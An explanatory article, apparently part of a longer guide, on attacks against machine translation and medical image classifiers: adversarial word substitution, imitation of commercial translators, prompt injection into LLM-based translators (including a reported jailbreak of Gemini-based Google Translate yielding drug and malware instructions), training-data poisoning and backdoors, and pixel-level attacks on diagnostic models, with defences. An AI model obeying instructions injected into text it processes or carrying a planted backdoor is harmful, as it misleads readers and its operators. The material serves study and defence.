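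All of these are evasion attacks. An attacker who wants to spoil a translation or insert a particular word into it can't simply write something different, because the translator would translate the new text correctly and anyone who reads the source language could hold the attacker responsible for what it says. The attack is useful only if readers of the translation understand something different from what readers of the original understand.

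### Searching for misleading words

A translation model turns each word piece into an embedding vector, which is a long list of numbers. Pieces with related meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. Unlike words, these vectors can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to work out how to move each vector to make the correct translation less likely. The new vector usually doesn't match any real word piece, so the attacker replaces it with the nearest vector that does and repeats the process from there.

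Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, built an attack on this idea. Their program looks for the altered sentence with the lowest value of

A + αS + βF

A is the average logarithm of the probability that the translator gives to each piece of the correct translation, so a low value means the translator is close to going wrong. S is the average distance in meaning between the original word pieces and their replacements, with unchanged pieces adding nothing. F measures how improbable the new sentence is under a language model, which penalises bad grammar. The attacker chooses α and β to set how much meaning and fluency count. Without S and F, the program could replace the whole sentence with nonsense.

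In *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, also from 2023, Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues found another way to get back to real words. Their program gives every word piece in the vocabulary a probability of appearing at each position in the sentence, and the original pieces start with the highest probabilities. Probabilities can change smoothly, so the program can adjust them using the gradient. After 100 rounds, it draws 100 sentences at random from these probabilities and keeps the one that damages the translation most.

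To measure the damage, they used BLEU, a standard automatic score that compares a translation with a reference translation, usually by a person. Software calculates what share of the translation's words also occur in the reference (p₁), and does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). The score is

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is lower. Identical wording scores 100. Since there are many good ways to translate a sentence, even strong systems score far below that. Google Translate scored 32 on a standard set of English news sentences translated into German in 2020.

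The relaxation attack counted as successful if the BLEU score fell by more than half. On 1,000 news sentences, it succeeded for 65% to 73%, depending on the language and which of two translation models it attacked. It changed 9% to 13% of the word pieces. The average similarity between the original and altered sentences was 0.85 to 0.87, where 1 means the same meaning, but a model estimated these scores. In a black-box version, the researchers prepared the probabilities on one model and tried the 100 sampled sentences on the other. This worked for 66% of English sentences translated into French, about as well as the white-box attack.

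### Copies of Google, Bing and Systran

An attacker doesn't have the parameters of a commercial translator, but he can train a copy. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the Google, Bing and Systran translators. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations, and trained their own models on the pairs. On news sentences, Bing scored 32.9 BLEU and its copy 32.4. They estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

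They then used gradients to attack the copies and submitted the resulting sentences to the real services. In one test, they took 200 English sentences whose German translation contained a word with a known opposite, and tried to make the translator output the opposite. They barred their program from inserting the English word for that opposite or a synonym of it.

| Service | Sentences that fooled the copy | Share of those that also fooled the service | Service fooled, share of all 200 |
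|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% | 18% |

These odds are good enough for an attacker who needs only one working sentence, because he can prepare several and test them on the service before using one. In another example, changing the temperature in a cry for help from 100°F to 102°F caused Google to translate it as 22°C, a mild temperature.

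Wallace and colleagues also looked for phrases that would cause mistranslations in any text. One such phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences. This could remove a clause from a contract without leaving a gap in the translation. But the phrase was gibberish, so anyone who read the original would notice it. The same is true of another attack, which used nonsense English that Bing translated into a threat in German. Such inputs could embarrass the company that runs the translator, but they are unlikely to deceive two parties who both read the document carefully.

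The researchers told the three companies about the weaknesses and proposed a defence against copying. The translator produces 100 alternative translations of each sentence and returns one that is still good but pushes the copy's training in the wrong direction. In a test on their own model, this lowered the translator's score by 0.8 BLEU and the copy's by 1.8. The share of nonsense attacks that carried over fell from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on the setting. This is a small gain, since a service would have to do the extra work on every request.

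All these attacks targeted models built only for translation, and Google has since moved its service to a general language model. Recent experiments on language-model translators have mostly tested injected instructions, so it is unclear how well the older word substitutions would work on such translators.

### When is a changed translation wrong?

The success rates of the word-substitution attacks may also be too high. If an attack changes a sentence's meaning, BLEU still compares the new translation with the old reference, so the score falls even when the new translation is correct.

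One of Sadrizadeh and colleagues' examples of the relaxation attack has this problem. The program changed "working group" to "working Players" in a sentence about a committee on migration. The German translation kept the odd name in English and translated the rest correctly. A reader of the English would have been as puzzled as a reader of the German, but the researchers present this as a successful attack that kept the sentence similar.

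*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a supposed synonym changed a Chinese sentence about "high and new technologies" into one about "high-level leadership". The English translation followed the change, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 39 to 3 because the reference still mentioned technology. Opposites can also be mistaken for synonyms. "Win" and "lose" occur in similar sentences, so the vectors that represent them can lie close together, and a program that substitutes the nearest word may reverse the meaning.

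The researchers proposed a test that needs no reference for the altered sentence. They translate each sentence into the other language and back again, and calculate

E = S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′)

Here x is the original sentence and x̂ is the version that comes back, while x′ is the altered sentence and x̂′ is its returned version. S is the BLEU similarity between a sentence and its returned version. If the original comes back nearly intact and the altered sentence comes back mangled, E is large, and the translator has probably mishandled the alteration. Because the test compares each sentence only with its own returned version, an alteration that changes the meaning doesn't by itself count as an error.

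This is fairer than the old measure, but it can miss serious errors. If a 30-word sentence comes back with only one word in the middle replaced by its opposite, it still scores about 91 by the formula above. A targeted attacker wants this kind of error. Translating the text back can also undo an error. "Working Players" had stayed in English in the German text, so it would probably come back intact.

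A translation can also be wrong because it stays the same when it should change. Zhang and colleagues cite an example that users reported to Google in October 2020, a sentence saying that Biden had won the election. When someone replaced "win" with "lost", the Chinese translation still described a victory. A program that searches only for altered translations would have missed this error.

### Translators that can follow instructions

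A developer can also build a translator by giving a language model an instruction such as "translate the following text into French". The source text may then contain its own instructions, as an email can when a spam filter is built this way.

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) took 817 questions in English, along with their German, French, Romanian and Russian translations, and put a sentence in front of each that told the model to answer the question instead of translating it. BLEU was useless for measuring whether the model had translated the question or answered it. In one example, the reference translation was "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation that used "films" for "movies" and "offensiveness" for "being offensive" scored only 23, while an output that answered the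 question, "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive", scored 39.

The answer scored higher because it shares a run of six words with the reference, while each changed word in the good translation breaks up the matching runs around it.

The researchers therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, as every correct translation should. This measure is also crude. Without an example translation to follow, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, often repeated the English question instead of translating it, and these outputs counted as successes because they ended in a question mark.

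When models translated into English, the share of outputs ending in a question mark fell from 90%–93% without the injected sentence to 63%–76% with it. When they translated out of English, it fell from 71%–75% to 49%–55%. Sun and Miceli-Barone think that an English question distracts the models more because they learned mostly from English text. The two directions are not strictly comparable, since some of the weaker models could translate only out of English.

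Larger models were not always safer. Among OpenAI's older GPT-3 models, a mid-sized one was the most accurate at translating attacked English questions into German or French, and the largest was much less accurate. Two later models of the same size as the largest did much better, possibly because their training had included computer code. Larger versions of Llama 2 were also more likely to answer a question instead of translating it when they had to translate into English without an example. A single example translation in the developer's instructions prevented this. These models are all old, and the injected sentence was blunt, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The newer experiments below suggest that the finding about size has held up better.

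### Google Translate in February 2026

Google moved Translate to its Gemini language models in December 2025. About two months later, a Tumblr user found that the service would sometimes answer a question instead of translating it, as The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports. The user had entered a question in a foreign language and added an instruction in English. Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in getting models to break their rules, then used the same technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware.

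Other people who tried the attack got mixed results. It worked for some in a desktop browser but not for others, and apparently not on phones. One person could reproduce it only with automatic language detection switched on. Google may have been running several translation models at once, with only the Gemini-based one vulnerable, but outsiders couldn't confirm which model they had reached. When asked, the system gave its name as Gemini 1.5 Pro, an answer The Decoder rightly treats as unreliable.

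The Decoder reports no comment from Google and no fix. On 10 February, some users could no longer get the service to answer questions, but at least one other user still could around then. Google may have been gradually introducing a fix, or the users may have reached different models. There seems to be no public confirmation of either explanation.

In these tests, the same person typed the instruction and saw the answer, so nobody was deceived. The technique bypassed Google's restrictions on harmful content, which matters to Google, but that person could have tried a chatbot instead. The technique would be more dangerous if an attacker put an instruction in a web page or a letter for someone else to translate. The reader might then mistake text chosen by the attacker for a translation. No such case seems to be known.

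### Separating the text from the instructions

A developer can try to show the model more clearly which part of the input to translate. Qin, Zhu and colleagues measured how much this helps in *BASIS*, a preprint from August 2026. For each of four tasks, they wrote six prompts, each adding something to the one before, and inserted instructions telling the model to output a fixed phrase. The results below are for translation into Chinese by Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 500 attacked texts per prompt.

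| What the prompt adds | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| Plain description of the task | 88.6% |
| Description moved to a separate system message | 92.4% |
| Tags around the source text | 71.8% |
| The word "Translation:" at the end | 58.8% |
| Reminder of the task after the source text | 37.4% |
| Warning not to obey instructions in the text | 38.0% |

Repeating the task after the text helped a great deal, and the explicit warning added nothing. Some of the fixed phrases were codes, which would look the same in a correct Chinese translation, so the automatic count may include a few texts that the model translated properly. This is unlikely to change the overall result.

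Translation was the least robust of the four tasks. The researchers estimate that, on average across six models, about 27% of attacks on translation failed with the plain prompt and 49% with the strongest. For answering questions about a passage, the figures were 62% and 83%. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model that has to reproduce everything in a text is more likely to act on an instruction within it.

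The prompt also affected whether the larger model resisted more attacks than the smaller one. Averaged over all four tasks, Qwen3-32B resisted about 21% of attacks with the plain prompt, while a version about fifty times smaller resisted 42%. With the strongest prompt, the large model resisted 84% and the small one 52%. A model that is better at following instructions seems more likely to follow the attacker's if the developer's instructions are weak, but more likely to follow the developer's if they are clear.

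BASIS is a further defence that examines the model while it processes the input. At each step, a language model gives some parts of the input more weight than others, a mechanism called attention. BASIS calculates how this weight is divided between the developer's instructions and the source text. From these figures, one small classifier predicts whether the text contains an injected instruction, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. The system refuses to translate only if both predictions are positive.

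With the strongest prompt, this reduced successful injections against Qwen3-32B from 38% to 10%, but it refused 38% of the attacked texts that the model would have translated correctly. An ordinary detector would refuse all such texts, because it rejects any text in which it finds an injection. Meta's detector PromptGuard also flagged 74% of the clean texts in the translation test.

BASIS flagged none of the clean texts when it protected Qwen3-32B, but these were news sentences, which seldom contain instructions. Manuals, recipes and business letters would be a harder test because they are full of instructions that have to be translated. When the researchers optimised injections against the system's second classifier, the share that got through rose from 0.6% to 24%. They tested this attack only on judging whether reviews were positive or negative, a task where injections are easier to resist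 than in translation. To use BASIS, a developer also needs access to the model's internal attention values, which companies that rent out models over the internet don't usually provide.

Instead of refusing suspicious texts, a service could also send them to a conventional model that can only translate. Sun and Miceli-Barone prepared their test questions with one such model, mBART-50, because it has "no tendency to answer questions". The service would lose whatever quality the language model adds and would again be exposed to the older attacks. The relaxation attack succeeded on about two thirds of sentences against the same family of models. However, an attacker would have to know which translator will receive the text or write one that works on both.

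### Checking the finished translation

Software can easily detect some errors without understanding either language. It can compare the numbers in the source and the translation, and if it also converted units, it would have caught 102°F becoming 22°C. It can also check that the translation isn't much too short and that a question is still a question. These checks take almost no computation, but they don't detect a verb whose meaning has been reversed.

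Quality estimation uses a model to score a translation from the source and the output, without a reference translation. It may catch missing clauses and outputs that aren't translations. But the model is learned, so an attacker who can obtain its scores could search for a wrong translation that it rates highly. If it is built on a language model, instructions injected into the source text may affect it too.

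Comparing a translation with one from a second system offers stronger protection against word substitutions, because an attack on one model often fails on another. Wallace and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the same data, and only 11.5% of the nonsense attacks on one also worked on the other. But translations from two systems also differ when there is no attack. Two models trained on identical data, with only a different random starting point, scored 62 BLEU when their outputs were compared with each other. A service therefore has to compare meanings rather than words, which probably requires another model. The protection is also weaker if both systems were trained on the same poisoned web text, or if both are language models that follow the same injected instruction.

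A bilingual reviewer remains the most reliable check, particularly for a single changed word. Reviewing every web page and message this way is impractical, so it makes sense to reserve it for translations that could lead to an arrest, a medical treatment or a signature. The reviewer should compare the complete translation with the original as its intended readers see it. Someone who reads only the translation can judge its fluency but won't notice a missing clause.

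## Can someone plant a false translation in the training data?

An attacker who poisons a translation system's training data can make it mistranslate text that the attacker never altered. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, trained a system that turned an unaltered German question about what the EU was doing to help refugees in Turkey into a question about what it was doing to stop them. The system had learned the error from false examples, and it still translated the German words for "help" and "refugees" correctly when they occurred apart.

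The trigger for this backdoor is a phrase that ordinary people write anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the translator is trained.

### Where the sentence pairs come from

A conventional translation model learns from millions of sentences paired with their translations. Paying translators to write that many would cost too much, so developers collect them from the web. Their software searches archived pages for two that seem to be translations of each other, splits both into sentences and matches them up. A filter then scores each pair and discards those that don't seem to correspond. Anyone can publish a page in two languages, and Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use, includes many blogs.

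Back-translation creates additional training pairs from text in a single language. To improve a German-to-English translator, a developer collects English text and has an English-to-German model translate it. The translator then trains on the machine-made German as the source and the original English as the correct translation. The German may be clumsy, but the translator gets more examples of English written by people. An outsider can influence these pairs just by publishing English text.

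### False pairs on bilingual pages

Xu and colleagues made a false translation pair by changing "help refugees" to "stop refugees" in the English half of a correct pair and leaving the German unchanged. The rest of the pair still matches, so a filter that scores whole sentences is unlikely to reject it.

The researchers inserted false sentence pairs into copies of 48 bilingual news articles from the UN Refugee Agency. They then ran Bitextor, the software behind one of the largest public collections of sentence pairs, with a strict filter setting. It kept 35% of the false pairs, compared with 42% of correct pairs inserted in the same way. For sentences of 20 to 30 words, it kept 48% of the false pairs. The researchers assumed that a crawler would save the attacker's pages.

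The researchers then used 29.6 million pairs to retrain the German-to-English system that had won a 2019 competition. This time the false pairs translated the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants".

| False pairs added | Share of training pairs | Attack success rate | BLEU on ordinary news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
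| 2,048 | 0.007% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The BLEU score hardly changes, so a developer who measured only general quality would not notice the attack. If the mining software kept 48% of what it found, an attacker would have to publish about 4,300 false pairs to get 2,048 into the training data. That is feasible because one page can hold many pairs. Xu and colleagues estimate that 4,096 pairs might take dozens of pages.

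Of three model designs the researchers compared, the one that translated best, as measured by BLEU score, also learned the false translation most easily.

### Why rare names are easier targets

False translation pairs compete with the correct pairs for the same phrase. The 29.6 million pairs included 6,356 in which "immigrants" was translated correctly, and the attacker needed about 2,000 false pairs to succeed half the time. In a much smaller corpus of 197,000 pairs, from which the researchers had removed every correct example, 32 false pairs were enough for a success rate of at least 65%. When they put 16 correct pairs back, the attacker needed about twice as many false ones to reach 80%.

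The names of newly elected politicians, small companies and new medicines are the easiest to attack because the training data may contain few or no correct translation pairs for them. For much the same reason, poisoned mail distorts a spam filter's scores most for rare words.

The attack's success depends on the number of false and correct pairs as well as their ratio. When Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of both, the attack succeeded more often with 1,024 of each than with 16 of each. Across ten adjectives placed before "immigrants", the attack also tended to work better with the rarer ones, probably because they appeared mostly in the false pairs in the training data.

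### Poisoning text in a single language

In *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker publishes only English text to make a German-to-English translation system write "reprobate Albert Einstein" where the German has only the name. The researchers built their poisoned sentences in two ways.

An injection attack adds the insult to ordinary English sentences about Einstein. This method is weak because the English-to-German model usually translates the insult too, so the resulting pair is correct. The translator still learns that the insult often comes before Einstein's name in English, but it takes many such sentences to affect its output.

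A smuggling attack uses only sentences in which the English-to-German model leaves the insult out. Back-translation then pairs a clean German sentence with an insulting English one, as the attacker wants. Translation models sometimes skip a word, particularly in the middle of phrases that are common in their training data. When the researchers had two commercial services translate a sentence about "reprobate Albert Einstein" into German, French and Chinese, five of the six translations dropped the insult. To get enough sentences that work, the researchers had a language model write new ones around phrases that had already worked.

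They first tried both methods on a small translator trained on about 200,000 real pairs and 200,000 English sentences, with 1,024 poisoned sentences for each target.

| Planted phrase | Injection | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| "dopey" Albert Einstein | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman" Van Gogh | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome" cigarette | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat" earth | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Injection worked about as well as smuggling, or better, on three of the targets, but it barely worked on "earth". Both "earth" and "flat" were common in the training text, so the translator had plenty of correct examples. These tests also allowed the attacker a lot of poisoned text, about 0.5% of the English sentences. With only 64 poisoned sentences, injection succeeded less than 10% of the time on every target.

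The frequently quoted figure of 0.02% comes from a larger test with five million real pairs and five million English sentences. The researchers again added 1,024 poisoned sentences to the English ones. Injection succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but smuggling succeeded 43% of the time, even when the researchers repeated the real pairs several times in training to outweigh the poison. The 0.02% therefore applies to smuggling attacks. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's English-to-German model, because sentences chosen with Google Translate worked nearly as well.

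In a corpus of five million pairs, 0.02% is 1,000 sentences, and the 0.007% at which Xu and colleagues passed 50% is about 350. But 350 might not be enough for "immigrants". If the word were as common in this corpus as in the original, it would have roughly 1,070 correct pairs. The ratio of false to correct pairs would then be the same as in the original experiment, but the attack works less well when both numbers are small. For a name with no correct pairs, 350 might be far more than the attacker needs.

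### Entering through a smaller language

Many translation systems handle dozens of languages in one model, so false training data for one language pair can affect translations in another. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues put 1,024 false sentence pairs into the Malay–Javanese part of a training set of about 99 million pairs. They then tested translation from Indonesian into English, for which the training pairs were clean. The planted word appeared in up to 20% of the translations.

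Malay and Indonesian share many words, and the model uses the same parameters for both. The model can therefore learn to connect a word with its false translation whichever language the word comes from. The effect didn't spread when the researchers planted Tamil words, because no other language in the model uses Tamil script.

Few developers can read Malay and Javanese, so they depend on automatic filters. The researchers tried discarding the fifth of the data that looked least like the right languages. This removed about half of the false pairs made by the most successful method, which put Indonesian and English sentences where Malay and Javanese belonged. It removed almost none of the pairs made by replacing single words, and that method still succeeded about 13% of the time.

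### Do these numbers hold for language models?

Newer translators are often general language models, which learn from far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents however much text the model learned from. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size. In the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

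The backdoor made the model produce gibberish rather than a mistranslation after a trigger string. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but the model continued writing in German and did not mistranslate anything.

This near-constant number seems to conflict with the results for "immigrants", where 32 false pairs were enough in a small corpus but about 2,000 were needed in a large one. The difference may arise because false translations compete with correct ones. A larger corpus contains more correct translations of a common word, but an unusual trigger string rarely occurs even in a large amount of clean text. If so, the 2025 finding applies more to rare names than to everyday words. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

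No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to plant a particular mistranslation in a language-model translator. The nearest is *Gaperon* (2025), which describes an English–French language model whose developers planted harmless backdoors for others to study. Sequences of three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. This language-switching backdoor worked even though the model had seen each poisoned sample only once among trillions of word pieces. It, too, changes the language of the output rather than the meaning of a translation.

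Evidence is mixed on whether poisoning spreads between languages in such models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result for OpenAI's GPT-4o in which poisoning one or two languages affected more than ten others, usually with over 90% success. Its own test on three smaller models, poisoned in English or Chinese, found hardly any transfer.

Getting 250 documents into the training data is harder than publishing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chances for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of archived pages. In simulations, 72% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that poison aimed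 at a random page ends up in the training data. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting makes feasible. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. The filters were designed for English text, so bilingual comments might fare differently.

### Filtering out the false pairs

A filter that looks for small mismatches can do better than one that scores whole sentences. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that first works out which words in a sentence and its translation correspond. It then uses a language model to test whether the English becomes more natural when a suspicious phrase is deleted or replaced. If this happens in enough of the sentences that contain the phrase, the filter removes them all.

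| Attack on German-to-English translation | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| One word inserted in paired data | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| Longer phrase inserted in paired data | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| Word replaced in paired data | 57.9% | 40.5% |
| Smuggling through English text | 63.8% | 10.7% |

Replaced words are the hardest to find because "stop refugees" is as natural in English as "help refugees". The averages also don't show how much results varied among the longer phrases, where the filter missed the attacks on "vaccine" and "immigrant" but stopped nearly all the others. In most tests, more than half of the sentences it removed were harmless, but they were too few to affect translation quality. The method also needs a good language model for the target language, so it is likely to be weakest for languages like Javanese, where developers most need help.

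### Trusted glossaries and clean data

To make the attack harder, a developer can add verified translations of sensitive terms to the training data. In the tests with "immigrants", each correct pair raised the number of false pairs the attacker needed. Repeating trusted pairs more often also partly protected the small translator against poisoned English text, but its BLEU score fell by more than 2 points. The researchers attribute most of that loss to a difference in subject matter, since the trusted pairs came from talks and the test sentences from news.

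Developers could also check names against a trusted glossary, but none of these studies measured how well that works. A glossary would catch a pair that gave a person the wrong name, but it would miss "reprobate Albert Einstein" because the name is correct. Xu and colleagues suggest also searching for unusual or insulting words near names, but they didn't test this. Phrases such as "help refugees" are even harder to protect, because nobody can list every ordinary phrase an attacker might choose.

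In the most encouraging result, Xu and colleagues poisoned a translator's first round of training and then trained it further on clean pairs, after which the false translation appeared at most 3% of the time. But the clean set contained 361,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the poisoned one, so a developer who finishes a large model with a small clean set may get much less protection. Poisoning the later data instead, with 32 false pairs, gave the 2019 competition winner a backdoor that worked nearly 80% of the time. Developers therefore have most reason to guard the last data a translator learns from.

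In language models, further training on clean data has weakened planted behavior by varying amounts. Souly and colleagues found that more clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't test the full training that turns a model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another. After training on clean instructions, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

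### Testing the finished translator

A developer can also run sentences containing sensitive names and phrases through the translator and check for added or reversed words. General tests are no substitute because they can miss a backdoor that only a specific trigger sets off. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in models that write computer commands, and without the trigger, the fully trained models gave the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples.

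Software can help check the results. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) provides German translations with deliberate errors, such as wrong numbers and reversed negations. Developers can use them to test whether a checking program notices serious mistakes. The paper doesn't measure how often such a program would expose a poisoned translator, and no one else appears to have done so.

Another check runs whenever someone uses the translator. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) estimates how probable the original sentence is, given the translation. A German sentence about helping refugees is an improbable source for an English one about stopping them. The paper reports that this mitigates attacks without retraining the translator. Wang and colleagues (2022) object that the defence has to alter the text being translated, which can leave the translation incomplete.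 The check could also fail if the model that estimates these probabilities was trained on the same false pairs, because it could then rate the German sentence as a probable source for "stop refugees".

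## How can a change too small to see alter a diagnosis?

An attacker can change every pixel in a scan by an amount nobody can see, and the effects on a diagnostic model add up. Tampering is harder to hide from users of a machine translation system, because the attacker has to replace whole words and a reader may notice.

### Adding up small changes

Suppose a program scores a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels by multiplying each of the 50,176 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results (the numbers are invented). Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. A healthy scan scores −1. The program converts this score into a probability of disease:

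p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For a score of −1, p is 0.27. The attacker now brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score a little, and together they raise it by

50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

The score is now about 0.97 and the probability is 0.72. Because the probability is above the threshold of 0.5, the model classifies the healthy scan as diseased, although a person would see no difference in the image.

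The attack works because all the changes push the score the same way. If the attacker brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With every weight exactly 0.01 in size, the score would typically move by only 0.009, which is 224 times less than under the attack. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail under attack.

In a neural network, the gradient plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

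x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct diagnosis y a low probability. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient ∇L is positive or negative. Each pixel's value then changes by ε, the maximum allowed. For the simple program above, no other attack within the same limit does better.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step size α and a fresh gradient each time:

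xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π keeps the total change within the limit. If a pixel started at brightness 100 and may change by at most 2, and the attack pushes it to 103, the projection sets it back to 102. PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed range, and an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result.

### Eyes, lungs and skin

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues used PGD against three diagnostic models that they had built to resemble the best published systems of the time. The first detected diabetic eye damage in retinal photographs, the second detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in skin photographs. The attack took 20 steps and changed each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of 255 brightness steps if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

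| Accuracy in % | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Crafted patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crafted patch, transferred | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

Under the white-box PGD attack, the models misclassified every image, and their average confidence rose from between 90% and 96% on unaltered images to 100%. A clinic therefore couldn't find the attacked images by looking for low-confidence results.

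For the transferred attacks, the researchers prepared the images on a separately trained second model. It had the same architecture as the target, so an attacker who guessed the architecture wrong would probably do worse. But guessing it was not very hard, because nearly all the successful medical models published by then had started from one of a few networks trained on everyday photographs, as these three had.

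A patch is a small, visible picture that the attacker pastes into the image. The researchers optimised each patch over the whole training set and averaged its effect over random positions, rotations and sizes, so the same patch works on images the attacker has never seen. Patches taken from real images with the opposite diagnosis did much less damage, so little of the effect comes from covering part of the image.

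Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who fixes a patch to the camera lens. A digital fingerprint made at the moment of capture would not reveal the patch, because the photograph would already contain it. This case remains hypothetical, since the experiment added its patches to existing images. All these figures are now old and come from research models rather than products.

### Why medical models are easy to fool

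Attacks on medical images succeed with smaller perturbations than attacks on everyday photographs. Ma, Niu and colleagues found this using the same three kinds of image in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), and they give two reasons. Some medical images are full of complex biological texture, which creates many regions where a small change has a large effect on the loss. The more important reason, in their view, is that developers take networks designed to sort photographs into about a thousand categories and use them for tasks with only a few. A network with so much spare capacity can fit its training images in a way that makes the loss rise steeply around each of them.

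*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests a further reason. The researchers used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. They took training images that a model had classified correctly, chose a random label for each, and used PGD to alter the image so that the model gave that label. A specialist would have seen ordinary images with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new model on these mislabeled images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones.

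The new model was more accurate than chance, which it could not have been if the perturbations had been meaningless noise. It reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides with nine possible classes, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

The perturbations must therefore contain faint patterns that accompany each diagnosis in the data. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. An attacker can replace such a pattern without changing the anatomy shown in the image. The weakness is hard to remove because a model that ignores these patterns loses some useful information.

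### What a radiologist would notice

An invisible perturbation is of limited use against a doctor, because it doesn't change what the doctor sees. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) that an expert may easily catch such an attack, because the model's answer contradicts the picture. But some programs work without an expert. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved one to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input.

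Zhou and colleagues tested alterations meant to fool both an AI model and radiologists. They trained image generators to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy mammograms and to remove it from diseased ones. The alterations changed the model's classification of 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancer changed the result in 42 of 44 images, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319. Five breast-imaging specialists, asked only to judge whether each image was genuine, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

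It is debatable whether the model made a mistake, because "no tumour" is a reasonable reading of a picture from which a program has removed the tumour. The study is better evidence about visible forgery than about changes too small to see.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. Their program adds noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray and has the diffusion model restore it. The description contains an invented word, and the program adjusts the numbers that represent the text until a classifier misclassifies the restored X-ray. The attacker never edits pixels directly, so the changes follow patterns the diffusion model has learned from other images.

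The researchers measured the damage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Three classifiers that looked for many diseases at once had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.83 before the attack and between 0.44 and 0.49 after it.

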